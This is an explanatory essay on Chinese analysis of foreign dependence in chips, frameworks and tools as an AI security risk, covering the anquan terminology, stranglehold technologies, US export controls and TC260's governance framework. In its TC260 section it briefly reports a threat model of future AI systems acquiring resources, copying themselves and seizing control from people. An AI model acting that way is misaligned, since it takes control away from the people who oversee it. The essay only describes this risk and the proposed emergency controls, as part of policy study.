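# Chokepoint technologies and self-reliance as AI security in Chinese analysis

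## What Chinese writers mean by AI security and the stranglehold problem

Artificial intelligence depends on a long supply chain of chips, manufacturing equipment, software and skilled people, and companies outside China control several parts of it. Many Chinese security scholars, engineers and officials count this dependence as an AI security risk in its own right, alongside the risks that a system misbehaves or is misused. If a foreign government forbids a sale or a company withdraws a licence, Chinese developers may be unable to build or maintain systems that others rely on. Chinese writers call this exposure the stranglehold problem (卡脖子, literally "gripping the neck"). A chokepoint technology is a component, tool or skill that creates it. The official answer is self-reliance (自立自强), the ability to develop key technologies at home, which need not mean ending exchange with other countries.

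Not all Chinese writers share this view. Some want self-reliance only in selected areas and otherwise favour open technology. Others would put the behaviour of AI systems first, whoever made them. The writers disagree partly over facts and partly because Chinese uses the same everyday word for "safety" and "security".

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidents and harmful behaviour, and security, meaning protection from adversaries. Context usually shows which one a speaker means, but a title offers little context. An article titled 人工智能安全 ("AI *anquan*") may be about chatbots that give dangerous medical advice, thieves who copy a model, or the loss of imported chips.

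The Chinese government's translators had to render *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", in a May 2025 white paper, Foreign Languages Press' *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025). One heading in the Chinese text uses a single *anquan* for networks, data and AI, which the English version translates as "cybersecurity, data security, and AI safety and security". Later, 生物安全 becomes "biosafety and biosecurity". The translators used both English words for AI and biology because nothing in the Chinese text justified dropping either.

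Other translators choose either "security" or "safety" for 安全. In 2022 the Office of the Central National Security Commission, the party body that directs security work, published a handbook with a section called 维护科技安全. The Center for Strategic Translation's English version, *Safeguard Technological Security* (2025), uses "security", which suits most of the section because it concerns rivalry and foreign suppliers. "Safety" would fit just as well in the closing paragraphs, on research ethics and early warning of risks from AI, gene editing and self-driving vehicles.

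In May 2026 Zhao Xingyu, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposed separate Chinese words for the two meanings of *anquan*, safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), would keep *anquan* for safety and translate security as *anbao* (安保), a word Chinese officials already use for the protection of staff and projects abroad. The paper opens with the UK government's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change was meant to stress national security and criminal misuse, yet Chinese technical writers commonly translate both words as *anquan*. Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby: in a safety problem the system harms its surroundings, and in a security problem something in the surroundings harms the system.

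A security failure can cause a safety failure, which Zhao gives as a reason to name the two separately. Suppose the makers of a self-driving car claim to have a remedy for every hazard they have identified. An attacker who bypasses the signature check on software updates could change a threshold in the car's perception software, and the makers' claim would no longer hold. Zhao argues that if the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may examine only the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model.

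Zhao does not want to rename existing laws and standards, and concedes that settled convention is the strongest objection. *Anquan* appears in the titles of the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and in the national standards for functional safety and for information security terms. Authors could give the official name and add the more exact term at first use. It is too early to tell whether others will follow.

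The self-reliance writers also use *anquan* for a country's ability to keep building AI systems, which even this distinction would not quite capture. Zhao's *anbao* covers intruders, misuse, supply-chain tampering and loss of service, all of which threaten a particular system or its data. A supplier that lawfully declines to sell the next generation of chips attacks no system, but it does reduce the country's ability to build more. Chinese writers count this as a matter of *anquan* because of security doctrine more than the word's dictionary meaning.

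### The holistic national security concept

Xi Jinping introduced the holistic national security concept (总体国家安全观) on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central National Security Commission. It treats many fields, from political stability to food and the deep sea, as parts of one national security. A booklet for the public from the Henan Provincial Department of Justice, *国家安全知识 100 题* ("100 Questions on National Security Knowledge", 2019), gives the standard summary: the people's security is the purpose, political security the root and economic security the foundation, with military, cultural and social security as safeguards and international security as a support. The 2025 white paper also counts science and technology among the safeguards. It lists 20 security domains, with separate entries for science and technology, AI and data. An author can therefore classify a chip shortage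 under science and technology and unsafe model behaviour under AI, or put both under the same one of these headings.

The government denies that this stretches security too far. The Center for Strategic Translation, an American body, calls it "a maximalist conception of security".

The Henan booklet repeats the definition in China's 2015 National Security Law, which describes national security as a condition in which the state's major interests are relatively free from danger and from internal and external threats, together with the ability to maintain that condition. If security includes the ability to remain secure, then relying on a supplier who could stop tomorrow is already a weakness, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Article 24 of the law directs the state to speed up the development of "autonomous and controllable" core technologies, according to the translation in the law firm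 Covington's *China Passes New National Security Law* (2015). The Chinese phrase, 自主可控, is also translated as "independent and controllable". It has become the policy standard for technology that China can make, inspect, change and keep running without foreign permission.

Chinese writers discussed from the start what science and technology security should cover. Within months of Xi's 2014 speech, the science ministry's research office helped convene a round table on the term's meaning and boundaries, and Science and Technology Daily published extracts in *科技安全* (2014) ("Science and Technology Security"). The 2022 handbook shows what the party came to emphasize. It puts self-reliance first and insists that key core technologies "cannot be bargained, bought, or begged for". It names high-end chips, industrial software, oil and gas, seeds and scientific instruments as targets. It also calls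 for China to rely mainly on people it has trained itself, so that its supply of talent becomes independent and controllable too. The handbook's route to self-reliance is indigenous innovation (自主创新), meaning research and development that Chinese institutions lead and own, though it adds that this must not go on behind closed doors. It discusses technology as a source of harm only towards the end.

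Researchers sort the field in a similar way. In *Construction of a Technological Security Risk Monitoring and Early Warning System*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) named four risks: sharper international rivalry, lack of independent control, improper use of technology, and problems in developing talent. Improper use is closest to what an English-speaking engineer would call safety.

Readers who rely only on official English texts may miss how prominent the stranglehold problem is. In the Chinese text of the Foreign Languages Press edition, the government admits, when describing risks in key sectors, that others still control some key core technologies. The English text omits this admission and translates 卡脖子 ("stranglehold") technologies as "critical technologies".

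### The layers of an AI system

Foreign dependence means something different at each level of an AI system. Chips are the lowest level. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, which specialised chips do far faster than ordinary processors. Engineers call this processing power *compute*. Producing chips requires design software, chemicals, and lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon.

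The software that drives the chip comes next. It turns general instructions into ones that the particular chip can carry out. Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, supplies a toolkit called CUDA for its own products, and China's Huawei supplies one called CANN for its Ascend chips. Programmers who have tuned their code to one toolkit may have to rewrite much of it to switch to the other.

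Most developers use the toolkit indirectly, through a framework, which is a software library that contains the standard parts for building and training a model. The best known is PyTorch, which began at the American company Meta. Baidu makes PaddlePaddle, and Huawei makes MindSpore. Developers can use a framework to train a foundation model, a large general model that many applications are built on. Some companies release open-weight models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone with enough compute can run and adapt the model. Other companies keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access. Developers also need data and skilled engineers. A model learns from the text, images and records that its developers collect, and fairly few engineers know how to make all these parts work together.

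The effect of a supply cut-off (断供), in which a foreign government or company stops providing something, therefore depends on what is cut off. Chips already in a data centre keep working, but no more arrive. A downloaded framework stays on the user's machines, but updates may stop. Access to a model on someone else's servers can end immediately.

### How the stranglehold problem became a national concern

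The worry predates AI policy. According to *Decoding China's Technology and Industrial Policy* (2024), "core technologies" became a prominent term in China's 2006 science and technology plan. The planners already believed that China could not buy the important ones, but they expected Chinese firms to master them by joining the world economy. By 2016 the State Council was warning that others controlled some key core technologies, though the main concern was still that the economy would be stuck with low-value work.

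In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, for seven years, after finding that ZTE had misled officials about its punishment of staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine and replace its board. In May 2019 the department put Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. Google stopped providing its Android services for new Huawei phones. In 2020 the United States also restricted chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and Huawei lost the Taiwanese manufacturer of its most advanced chip designs.

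The Asymmetric, a newsletter on technology and industry, traces the chokepoint idea's influence on Chinese opinion to these two episodes. A decision in Washington had nearly stopped one leading company and badly damaged another. Beijing set up a national system for technology security, and China's main science funding body began an emergency project on the problem.

The best-known inventory of chokepoints dates from the first of the two cases. Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper under the Ministry of Science and Technology, ran 35 articles on them from April to July 2018, by the dates in The Register's *The semi-secret list of techs*. The Ministry of Education later put a summary online, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated as CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021). It ranges over aircraft steel, tunnel-boring machines,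 microscopes and much else. These are the entries with a bearing on AI:

| Entry | What the newspaper reported in 2018 | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lithography machines | The best Chinese machines worked at 90 nanometres, foreign ones at a dozen or so | Production of advanced chips |
| 2. Chips | Chinese factories mass-produced at 28 nanometres, the best foreign ones at 10 | Compute |
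| 3. Operating systems | Three US companies dominated phones and personal computers | Devices that run AI applications |
| 10. LiDAR | One US company held over 80 per cent of the market | Laser sensors for self-driving cars |
| 13. Industrial software | Three foreign companies took 70 per cent of world revenue in chip-design software | Design of AI chips |
| 21. Photoresists | China imported nearly all of those for liquid-crystal displays | Related light-sensitive coatings serve in chipmaking |
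| 34. Databases | A handful of US companies held most of the market | Storage of data |

The list includes no AI frameworks or models. The entry on chips mentions ZTE in its headline, and "core algorithms", at number 15, refers to the control of industrial robots rather than to AI. The list shows how dependent China's electronics industry was in 2018, but it is weak evidence about AI software. Some Chinese industry experts also think that people are too quick to call something a chokepoint. However, the entry on operating systems contains an argument that others later applied to AI frameworks. The newspaper observed that Chinese phone makers used Android for free but could lose their supply at any time.

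The reporters blamed domestic problems as well as foreigners. In its analysis of the full series, CSET found that many Chinese companies bought foreign components because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, and that discoveries in Chinese universities often failed to reach the market. In the most acute cases, the suppliers were one or a few firms in the United States or other democracies.

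In a speech to scientists on 11 September 2020, Xi said that some critical and core technologies were "subject to control by others" and that industry relied on imports for some components and raw materials (Xi 2020, *Xi Jinping’s Sept. 2020 Speech on Science and Technology Development*). He traced many of the bottlenecks to weak basic research, which no emergency programme can repair quickly. He also argued that the more China faces blockades, the less it should shut itself off. Xi did not mention AI in the speech. His examples included seeds, oil and medical equipment.

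The chip controls of October 2022 put AI at the centre. Export controls are government rules that forbid the supply of listed goods, software or services to foreign buyers, or require a licence for it. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for chips sold to China that exceeded set speeds for computing and for exchanging data with other chips. It also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the usual choice for training large models, exceeded these limits, so Nvidia offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the department changed its thresholds to cover those versions too, and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, and added about 140 organisations to the Entity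 List.

US export policy was less orderly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, dropped the licensing system in May, and in the summer allowed H20 sales again in return for a share of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. A Chinese buyer could see the relaxations as a relief, or as a warning that Washington can withdraw its permission just as quickly.

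Caixin Global's *China’s US Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026) explains that such controls work where one country dominates the market for something that others need, and includes American semiconductors and aircraft parts among its examples. China also has strong positions of its own and is learning to restrict other countries in the same way. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) reports that a Chinese team has drafted a list of possible restrictions in 63 technology sectors.

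### Who the authors are

How much a Chinese text reveals about state policy depends on who wrote it. Xi's speeches, the white paper and the commission's handbook are official positions, and some of their language is now in statute. Article 3 of the amended law in CSET's *China Cybersecurity Law* (2025) requires cybersecurity work to implement the holistic concept. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, called for greater technological self-reliance and better means of countering sanctions in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*. His position makes the article good evidence of what the ministry wants.

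Security think tanks have close ties to officials but do not speak for them. The most prominent is the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which has long-standing ties to the same ministry. Its vice president, Fu Xiaoqiang, wrote *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义* (2024), on the theory, practice and world significance of the holistic national security concept, and also holds a post at a research centre devoted to that concept. State academies employ scholars who do comparable work, such as Feng, a deputy director at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wrote *The Theoretical Foundation of the Global Security Initiative*.

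University authors can write more freely. Academics also publish in the journals of party schools, which train officials, so an article in one of these journals is not necessarily party policy. For example, Liu Yuejin, a professor at the University of International Relations in Beijing, published *国家安全学理论中概念及其定义的几个问题* ("Several Problems of Concepts and Definitions in National Security Theory") in the Central Party School's journal (Liu, 2023). Liu complains that scholars define their terms badly and wrongly treat definitions from policy documents and statutes as the standard.

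The engineering and science academies advise the government and publish their own journals, though here too an author may work elsewhere. *Understand interactive relationship between S&T security and economic security* (Guo and You, 2023) appeared in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but both authors work at the Academy of Military Sciences. Standards bodies write for engineers and companies. The most important for AI is the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, whose AI safety framework includes supply cut-offs among the risks. Its documents can influence companies even when they are not legally binding.

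Companies know the technology best, but they also have the strongest commercial interest in it. Huawei and Baidu may well be right about the security risk when they recommend Chinese frameworks, but the frameworks they recommend are their own products.

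## The case that foreign dependence is itself an AI security risk

The argument that foreign dependence is an AI security risk combines five claims: foreign suppliers can cut China off, foreign products may contain backdoors, foreign technology locks in its users, foreign law extends to Chinese systems, and falling behind is dangerous in itself. Chinese authors often make several of these claims at once, though each claim needs its own evidence and each risk its own remedy. Stockpiling chips, for example, would help if supplies were cut off, but not if the chips themselves had hidden flaws.

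### Five claims about dependence

The claim about supply cut-offs has the most evidence, since ZTE, Huawei and buyers of advanced AI chips have all experienced one. The standards committee TC260 makes the claim officially in its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), where it warns that certain countries may use "technology barriers and export restrictions" to disrupt the global AI supply chain and stop deliveries of chips, software and tools.

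Some writers count such a measure as a stranglehold before any government has adopted it. The Chinese law firm King & Wood (2026), in *上半年中国技术“卡脖子”几大事件之影响盘点* ("Major 'Stranglehold' Events in Chinese Technology in the First Half of the Year"), reviewed three proposals. Washington was considering export rules that might tie chip purchases to investment in the United States, a Senate bill aimed to stop sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union planned to support its own production of such chips. The firm advises companies to prepare while rules are still in draft, because it is often too late once they are final. This advice is reasonable, though the firm has a commercial interest in giving it. The European plan fits poorly with the other two, because it would take nothing away from China and is meant to make Europe less dependent on outsiders.

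TC260 warns that the toolkits, libraries and platforms developers use to build AI may contain accidental flaws or planted backdoors, which are hidden ways into a product that bypass its normal checks. The warning covers all suppliers, including Chinese ones. It becomes an argument about foreign dependence only if foreign suppliers are more likely to plant backdoors, or if Chinese users are less able to inspect foreign products. Both are plausible where a foreign government has power over a supplier that keeps its designs secret, but both still need evidence for each product. In 2025, Chinese regulators asked Nvidia for such evidence about its H20 chip.

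Even without a hostile government, users can be locked in to a supplier because switching would mean rewriting code, retraining staff and testing everything again. Liu and colleagues describe the barriers that first movers build around their underlying technology, and warn that Chinese companies could go on importing components and paying licence fees for a long time, and lose control over the direction of their own industry. Yang Miaoxin and colleagues (2024), in *大国博弈背景下人工智能对全球产业链安全的影响与治理*, a paper from Guangdong University of Foreign Studies on AI and the security of global industrial chains, also connect a monopoly on compute with technological dependence and closed markets. They propose international cooperation on compute, data and algorithms. Lock-in is mainly an economic problem until somebody threatens to cut off supply. It then becomes a security problem, because it determines how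 long users would need to switch.

The claim about foreign law usually concerns the United States. Zhao Jingwu (2025), who teaches law at Beihang University in Beijing, objects to long-arm jurisdiction (长臂管辖), the Chinese term for American attempts to apply American law to people and companies abroad, in *人工智能治理中的技术自主权* ("The Right of Technological Autonomy in AI Governance"). Zhao writes that the United States used the internet's root servers to shut down Iraq's network completely during the Iraq war. This is a poor example because root servers hold the top level of the internet's address book. Deleting Iraq's entry would have stopped people from finding sites by their .iq names, but it would not have disconnected the country. The 2020 restrictions on Huawei are better evidence because they applied to factories outside the United States. Foreign law can also harm a buyer who still receives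 supplies, if a licence comes with conditions the buyer would otherwise refuse.

The remaining claim is that a country that falls behind in AI is in danger even if its foreign supplies are never cut off. *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang, 2025) examines what Stargate, the large American AI infrastructure project that began in January 2025, means for China. Li and Yang work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the science ministry commissioned their research. They expect tighter technology blockades, fiercer competition in world markets and a contest for the best researchers. China would face the last two even if Washington lifted every export control.

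The slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全) sums up this claim. Official texts express similar ideas. On 19 April 2016, Xi told a meeting on cybersecurity that control of core technology by others was China's greatest hidden danger. The technology section of the party handbook of 14 April 2022, translated by the Center for Strategic Translation, comes close to the slogan's meaning without using it. The handbook calls technological backwardness one of the root causes of China's "falling behind and being beaten" in modern history, and says the gap will widen if China only imitates others. However, it also tells officials to promote innovation and prevent risks together, and TC260's principles give development and security equal emphasis. Taken literally, the slogan would rank slow development above every other danger, including AI that escapes human control.

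### The argument step by step

In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. National security includes the ability to remain secure, as well as freedom from present danger. This is a definition, and the 2015 National Security Law supplies it.
2. Important Chinese services and industries need AI systems, or soon will. This is an empirical claim.
3. Chinese organisations could not quickly replace some of the foreign chips, software and tools behind those systems. This is empirical, and the answer differs from product to product.
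4. A foreign government or company could exploit this position, and some have shown that they are willing to. This is empirical.
5. The damage to China would be serious. This is empirical too, but largely a forecast.
6. Foreign dependence is therefore a national security risk.
7. Whatever weakens a country's ability to build and maintain AI also weakens its AI *anquan*. This is a definition if *anquan* means security, and an empirical claim if it means safety.
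8. Foreign dependence is therefore an AI security risk in its own right.
9. More technology of China's own would reduce the risk at a bearable cost. This is empirical.
10. China should therefore pursue self-reliance as an AI security measure.

The argument requires only a small chance of a cut-off if the damage would be great, just as a hospital buys a generator without expecting a power cut. It also does not require anything to have gone wrong with a particular AI system.

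Cut-offs, backdoors and foreign law all fit the premise that someone could exploit China's dependence on foreign technology, and lock-in makes that technology slower to replace. Falling behind fits less well, because a rival can pull ahead without exploiting anyone. Treating it as a security risk requires the further premise that another country's lead is harmful in itself. That premise seems to have no limit, since some other country will always lead in something.

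Even authors who see foreign dependence as a security risk disagree about how strong that dependence is. In *DeepSeek重构AI产业链“韧性生态”* (2025), Liu Youjin and Li Wei of the business school at Hunan University of Science and Technology describe American policy as a series of precise strikes on key links in China's AI supply chain. They present the Chinese company DeepSeek as a way out, because it combined more efficient algorithms with open source. If they are right, China may need fewer of some parts that it cannot copy.

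The same argument applies to other countries. In *“主权人工智能”在“全球南方”的兴起及中国的合作应对*, Zhang Shuyan and Chen Zhimin (2026) of Fudan University make a similar case for "sovereign AI" in developing countries, using Brazil and Indonesia as examples. They argue that the state must take the leading role in AI safety because AI changes quickly and is hard to control, but should also stay open to others because the ingredients of AI cross borders. By the same reasoning, Brazil should worry about relying on Chinese AI. Zhang and Chen recommend that China offer open-source technology that partners can run locally. A partner could then keep its software if relations with Beijing soured, but it would still depend on others for chips.

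### Supply disruption and loss of control in TC260's framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its framework, with its own English text, on 9 September 2024. The committee lists 26 risks. It considers 13 inherent in the technology, such as biased or unexplainable output, and attributes the other 13 to the technology's use, such as cyberattacks and fraud.

Supply disruption appears in the inherent group, next to backdoors, although an export ban comes from a foreign government and not from the technology. Loss of human control comes last in the whole list, among the ethical risks of using AI. Here TC260 considers future systems that obtain outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to seize control from people. The committee offers these countermeasures:

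| | Supply disruption | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Technical measures | Consider the security of chips, software, tools, computing facilities and data sources; track and repair flaws | Equip AI systems in key sectors with efficient emergency controls |
| Governance measures | Share knowledge, release technology under open-source terms, develop chips, frameworks and software jointly, and diversify suppliers | Align development with human values, study how AI reaches decisions, register systems above a capability threshold, and rehearse emergencies |
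| Advice to users in key sectors | Strengthen supply-chain security and keep operations running | Keep AI under human authorisation and be ready to return to manual methods |

Supply chains have their own governance paragraph, but loss of control does not. The measures relevant to loss of control are scattered and also serve other purposes. Registration also helps against misuse, and research on explanations helps against ordinary errors. The emergency controls apply only to key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, although a system able to copy itself could come from anywhere.

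The measures on supply are more detailed, but not all of them address the danger. Repairing flaws helps against backdoors but not against an export ban. The governance paragraph addresses a ban through open source, joint development and a wider choice of suppliers. In the English text, TC260 does not call for independent and controllable technology, or for replacing foreign products with Chinese ones. It therefore supports the view that dependence is an AI security risk, but stops well short of concluding that China must own the technology. Nor does it reject export controls in principle, since elsewhere in the framework it tells Chinese suppliers to comply with export control requirements when they provide models and algorithms abroad.

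Version 2.0 appeared on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project on Chinese standards, the committee added a third group of risks for wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use. It also introduced five grades of risk and reorganised its advice around the stages of a system's life. Version 2.0 still covers supply-chain security, which Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists among the governance measures, together with open-source security.

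Between the two versions, TC260 expanded its treatment of how AI systems behave more than its treatment of supply. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies open models, social effects such as unemployment, and catastrophic risks as the subjects the committee treated more deeply. A new appendix puts loss of control at the top of its principles for trustworthy AI and requires that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the committee suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control", which would let an operator stop a system at once, though the detailed wording does not prove that anyone has built these controls. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told China Daily (2025) that the new material brings humanity's long-term survival within the scope of AI safety governance.

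The second version also describes risks in the committee's own remedy for dependence. In 2024 TC260 recommended open source as a protection against supply disruption. A year later, Sheehan and Singer report, it warned that defects in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals can more easily adapt such a model. It proposed assessing the spread of flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Releasing a model openly makes it hard for a supplier to withdraw, but also makes it hard to recall if it is flawed. TC260 has kept revising the document, and the newsletter AI Safety in China covered a version 3.0 in September 2026.

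### From a sense of security to a legal right

*人工智能与国家安全：从安全感到安全化* ("Artificial Intelligence and National Security", Li Yan 2024) distinguishes a "sense of security" (安全感), a clear understanding of why AI matters to national security and how it affects it, from "securitization" (安全化), the practical work that should follow. That work consists of designing and controlling a process that gives the state the capacity to protect itself in this field. Li Yan, who works on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a security think tank, thinks that practice has begun to advance while research still lacks a framework to guide it.

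Li Yan uses "securitization" for a task that the state ought to carry out well, which may surprise Western readers. In European international relations theory, the term usually means that leaders present an issue as a threat to survival and so justify exceptional measures, and many scholars use it as a warning. Li Yan's usage fits a definition of security that includes the ability to remain secure, but it applies to AI as a whole and gives foreign dependence no special priority.

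Zhao Jingwu goes further and proposes a "right of technological autonomy" (技术自主权). Chinese doctrine holds that each state has sovereignty over its own part of cyberspace, and legal scholars have extended this to data. Zhao argues that cyberspace also includes the technology that makes it work, so sovereignty must extend to AI and other basic information technology. The proposed right has three parts. The right of autonomous management lets a state decide the direction of its own research, the supply of data, compute and algorithms, and the rules on risk. The right of autonomous cooperation lets it choose its foreign partners without a third country obstructing it. The right of equal countermeasures lets it respond at the same level when another state attacks or threatens its capacity to innovate. The main examples of such a threat are American limits on chip exports and technology investment.

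Zhao Jingwu wants AI systems to run stably, recover quickly after an attack or fault, and comply with law and ethics. Zhao also thinks states should decide which foreign AI services may enter their markets. Zhao links these aims to self-reliance, arguing that a country can keep risks controllable only if it can innovate in AI independently.

The main objection, which Zhao Jingwu recognises, is that it is hard to say which acts violate the right. The United States also presents its chip rules as a matter of national security. Zhao Jingwu replies that one should first ask whether an act endangers network security and how far it affects a country's ability to innovate in AI, and then settle narrower questions, such as which technologies are critical. But the difficulty remains, since each government would answer the narrower questions in its own favour. Zhao Jingwu also condemns long-arm jurisdiction,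 yet would let a state exercise jurisdiction over activities abroad that affect the security of its own innovation. To prevent abuse, the proposal requires countermeasures to stay at an equal level, but the article gives no method for comparing, say, a ban on chips with a ban on minerals.

### Finding and monitoring dependencies

A government that sees foreign dependence as a security risk still has to find out which dependencies matter. *Chokepoint Consortium* (Laha, 2023) describes an emergency project that China's main science funding body began in April 2019, a few weeks before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Six lead scholars had one year to do the work. The largest grant, 250,000 yuan (about $35,000), went to Chen Jin, an innovation scholar at Tsinghua University.

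In a 2020 paper, Chen Jin and Zhu Ziqin set out how government bodies and others could jointly decide which technologies are chokepoints and coordinate work on them. Their plan included a national strategy for science and technology security, with an early-warning system. They argued that poor coordination between ministries prevented existing organisations from doing this, and called for higher-level leadership. In early 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission. Laha sees a resemblance between the commission and the proposal but thinks officials were probably already considering many of the consortium's ideas.

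Another project leader, Zhang Zhihe of Shaanxi Normal University, proposed a way to identify chokepoints that combines data such as patents with a Delphi survey, in which a panel of experts answers structured questionnaires. Patents can show who holds a technology, and experts can judge whether a substitute would work. The result depends heavily on the choice of experts. Zhang's team worked closely with a regional semiconductor association and two chipmakers to study integrated circuits. Such companies know where the difficulties lie, but they also stand to receive public money if the government declares their field a chokepoint.

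Liu and colleagues designed a permanent monitoring system for science and technology security in general. Organisations would pool reports of incidents, software flaws and threats, and analysts would use the data to train and test statistical models. They would set thresholds and issue a warning when an indicator crossed one. The system has a separate module for each of the four risks the team identified. The module on independent control would track the country's reliance on core foreign technology and its capacity to innovate. If the score fell below a minimum that assumes extreme conditions, the system would raise an alarm.

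The design covers both the stranglehold problem and the possibility that AI exceeds human control, in separate modules. It remains a sketch, because Liu and colleagues give no figures for the thresholds and report no trial on past events. It is also unclear what a model could learn from. Software flaws occur every day and leave plenty of data, whereas major supply cut-offs are rare and result from political decisions by foreign governments. An expert who reads draft American regulations might give earlier warning than a neural network. The team also concedes that technological dependence between countries helped them progress together in a more open period. A purchase that was once a benefit can therefore later count as a vulnerability, even if the product is unchanged.

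### The weakest step

The argument is weakest where it moves from national security to AI *anquan*. The experience of ZTE and Huawei shows that foreign governments are able and willing to exploit a lack of substitutes. If *anquan* means security, the step is true by definition and adds nothing to what the 2015 law already implies. If it means safety, the step is a causal claim, and no comparable experience shows that losing supply makes AI less safe. A US chip ban does not by itself make a hospital's diagnostic model more likely to mislead a doctor. A country with fewer advanced chips might even have fewer dangerous systems to control.

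Defenders can reply that AI systems need continuing support. A power company or hospital may depend on spare parts and security updates, and people could be harmed if these stopped. This is a good reply for systems already in use, and it explains why TC260 asks users in key sectors to keep their operations running. It gives less support to making the technology in China, because spare stock, a second supplier or a return to manual methods might protect the hospital sooner and more cheaply than a Chinese replacement.

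Zhao Jingwu replies with a more ambitious claim, that a state cannot control the risks of AI without an independent capacity to innovate. This would supply the missing connection between self-reliance and safety, and engineers who build a system plausibly learn things that outside inspectors do not. But Zhao supports the claim with reasoning about sovereignty, and gives no case in which a lack of Chinese technology prevented regulators from finding or correcting a fault. Chinese writers separately debate whether ownership makes AI safer.

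A more modest defence is that the connection is unnecessary. Under the holistic national security concept, supply disruption and loss of control can both be AI security risks without one causing the other, just as fire and theft are both risks to a house. TC260's list of 26 risks works this way. The defence is consistent, but the priority given to supply disruption must then depend on how likely and harmful it is compared with the other 25 risks. TC260's newer five-grade scheme is of limited help in making that comparison. It grades a risk by how intelligent the AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, and none of these criteria measures whether a foreign supplier could stop the system.

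## Chips and software frameworks as security dependencies

Foreign governments can do the most damage to Chinese AI by forbidding chip sales. They have less power over software, where the main problem for Chinese users is that switching is difficult. Chinese engineers often study chips and software together, because a chip is of little use without software written for it.

Engineers were linking chips and software frameworks with AI security before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022. Gao Lei, Fu Yongquan and colleagues (2021) examined China's core AI hardware and software in *我国人工智能核心软硬件发展战略研究*. The paper appeared in the Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal as part of a series on AI security and "independent and controllable" development.

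*大模型时代我国高密度算力安全及发展研究* (Wang Zhihong, Gong Zhenwei and colleagues, 2026) covers the dependence in more detail. This later article in the same journal is about the security and growth of China's high-density computing. Five of the seven authors work at Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing, and the others work at the engineering academy's strategy centre and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The engineering academy funded the work, so the article is expert advice and not a statement of policy.

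### From design to finished chip

Engineers design chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which arranges billions of transistors and checks that a factory can make the design. The leading suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and a division of Siemens. Chinese designers also depend on basic processor designs from the British company Arm, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 report from the Berlin think tank MERICS.

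A factory then builds the chip on a silicon wafer, layer by layer. A lithography machine projects each layer's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and it has never had permission to ship them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several exposures, which takes longer and makes errors more likely. MERICS found in 2025 that SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make chips of the 7-nanometre generation. All Chinese AI chip designers were competing for its capacity, and Huawei had access to up to 70 per cent of it.

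A fast processor also needs fast memory, because otherwise it sits idle while it waits for data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and linked to it by a very wide connection. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Wang and colleagues write that the Chinese company ChangXin has mastered the HBM2 generation, but they see a large gap between HBM2 and Micron's HBM3e.

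Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base with very fine wiring. It can also make up for weak fabrication. Huawei's Ascend 910C, for example, combines two older 910B processors in one package. China has plenty of ordinary packaging plants, but MERICS reports that companies had to adapt them for advanced packaging.

The effect of a cut-off depends on which of these supplies stops. The timings below are approximate because they depend on stocks and the terms of each order.

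| What a supplier withholds | What stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Expansion of data centres and replacement of failed chips | Deliveries end at once; installed chips can run for years |
| Design software | New designs and corrections to old ones | When licences expire or a factory's new process needs an updated version |
| Lithography machines | New production lines and finer patterns | Existing lines continue until they need foreign parts or servicing |
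| Manufacturing at a foreign factory | All further production of the chips made there | After any period of grace; Huawei had about four months in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Completion of new AI chips | When stocks run out |
| Advanced packaging | Assembly of processors with their memory | Within weeks, unless another plant can take over |

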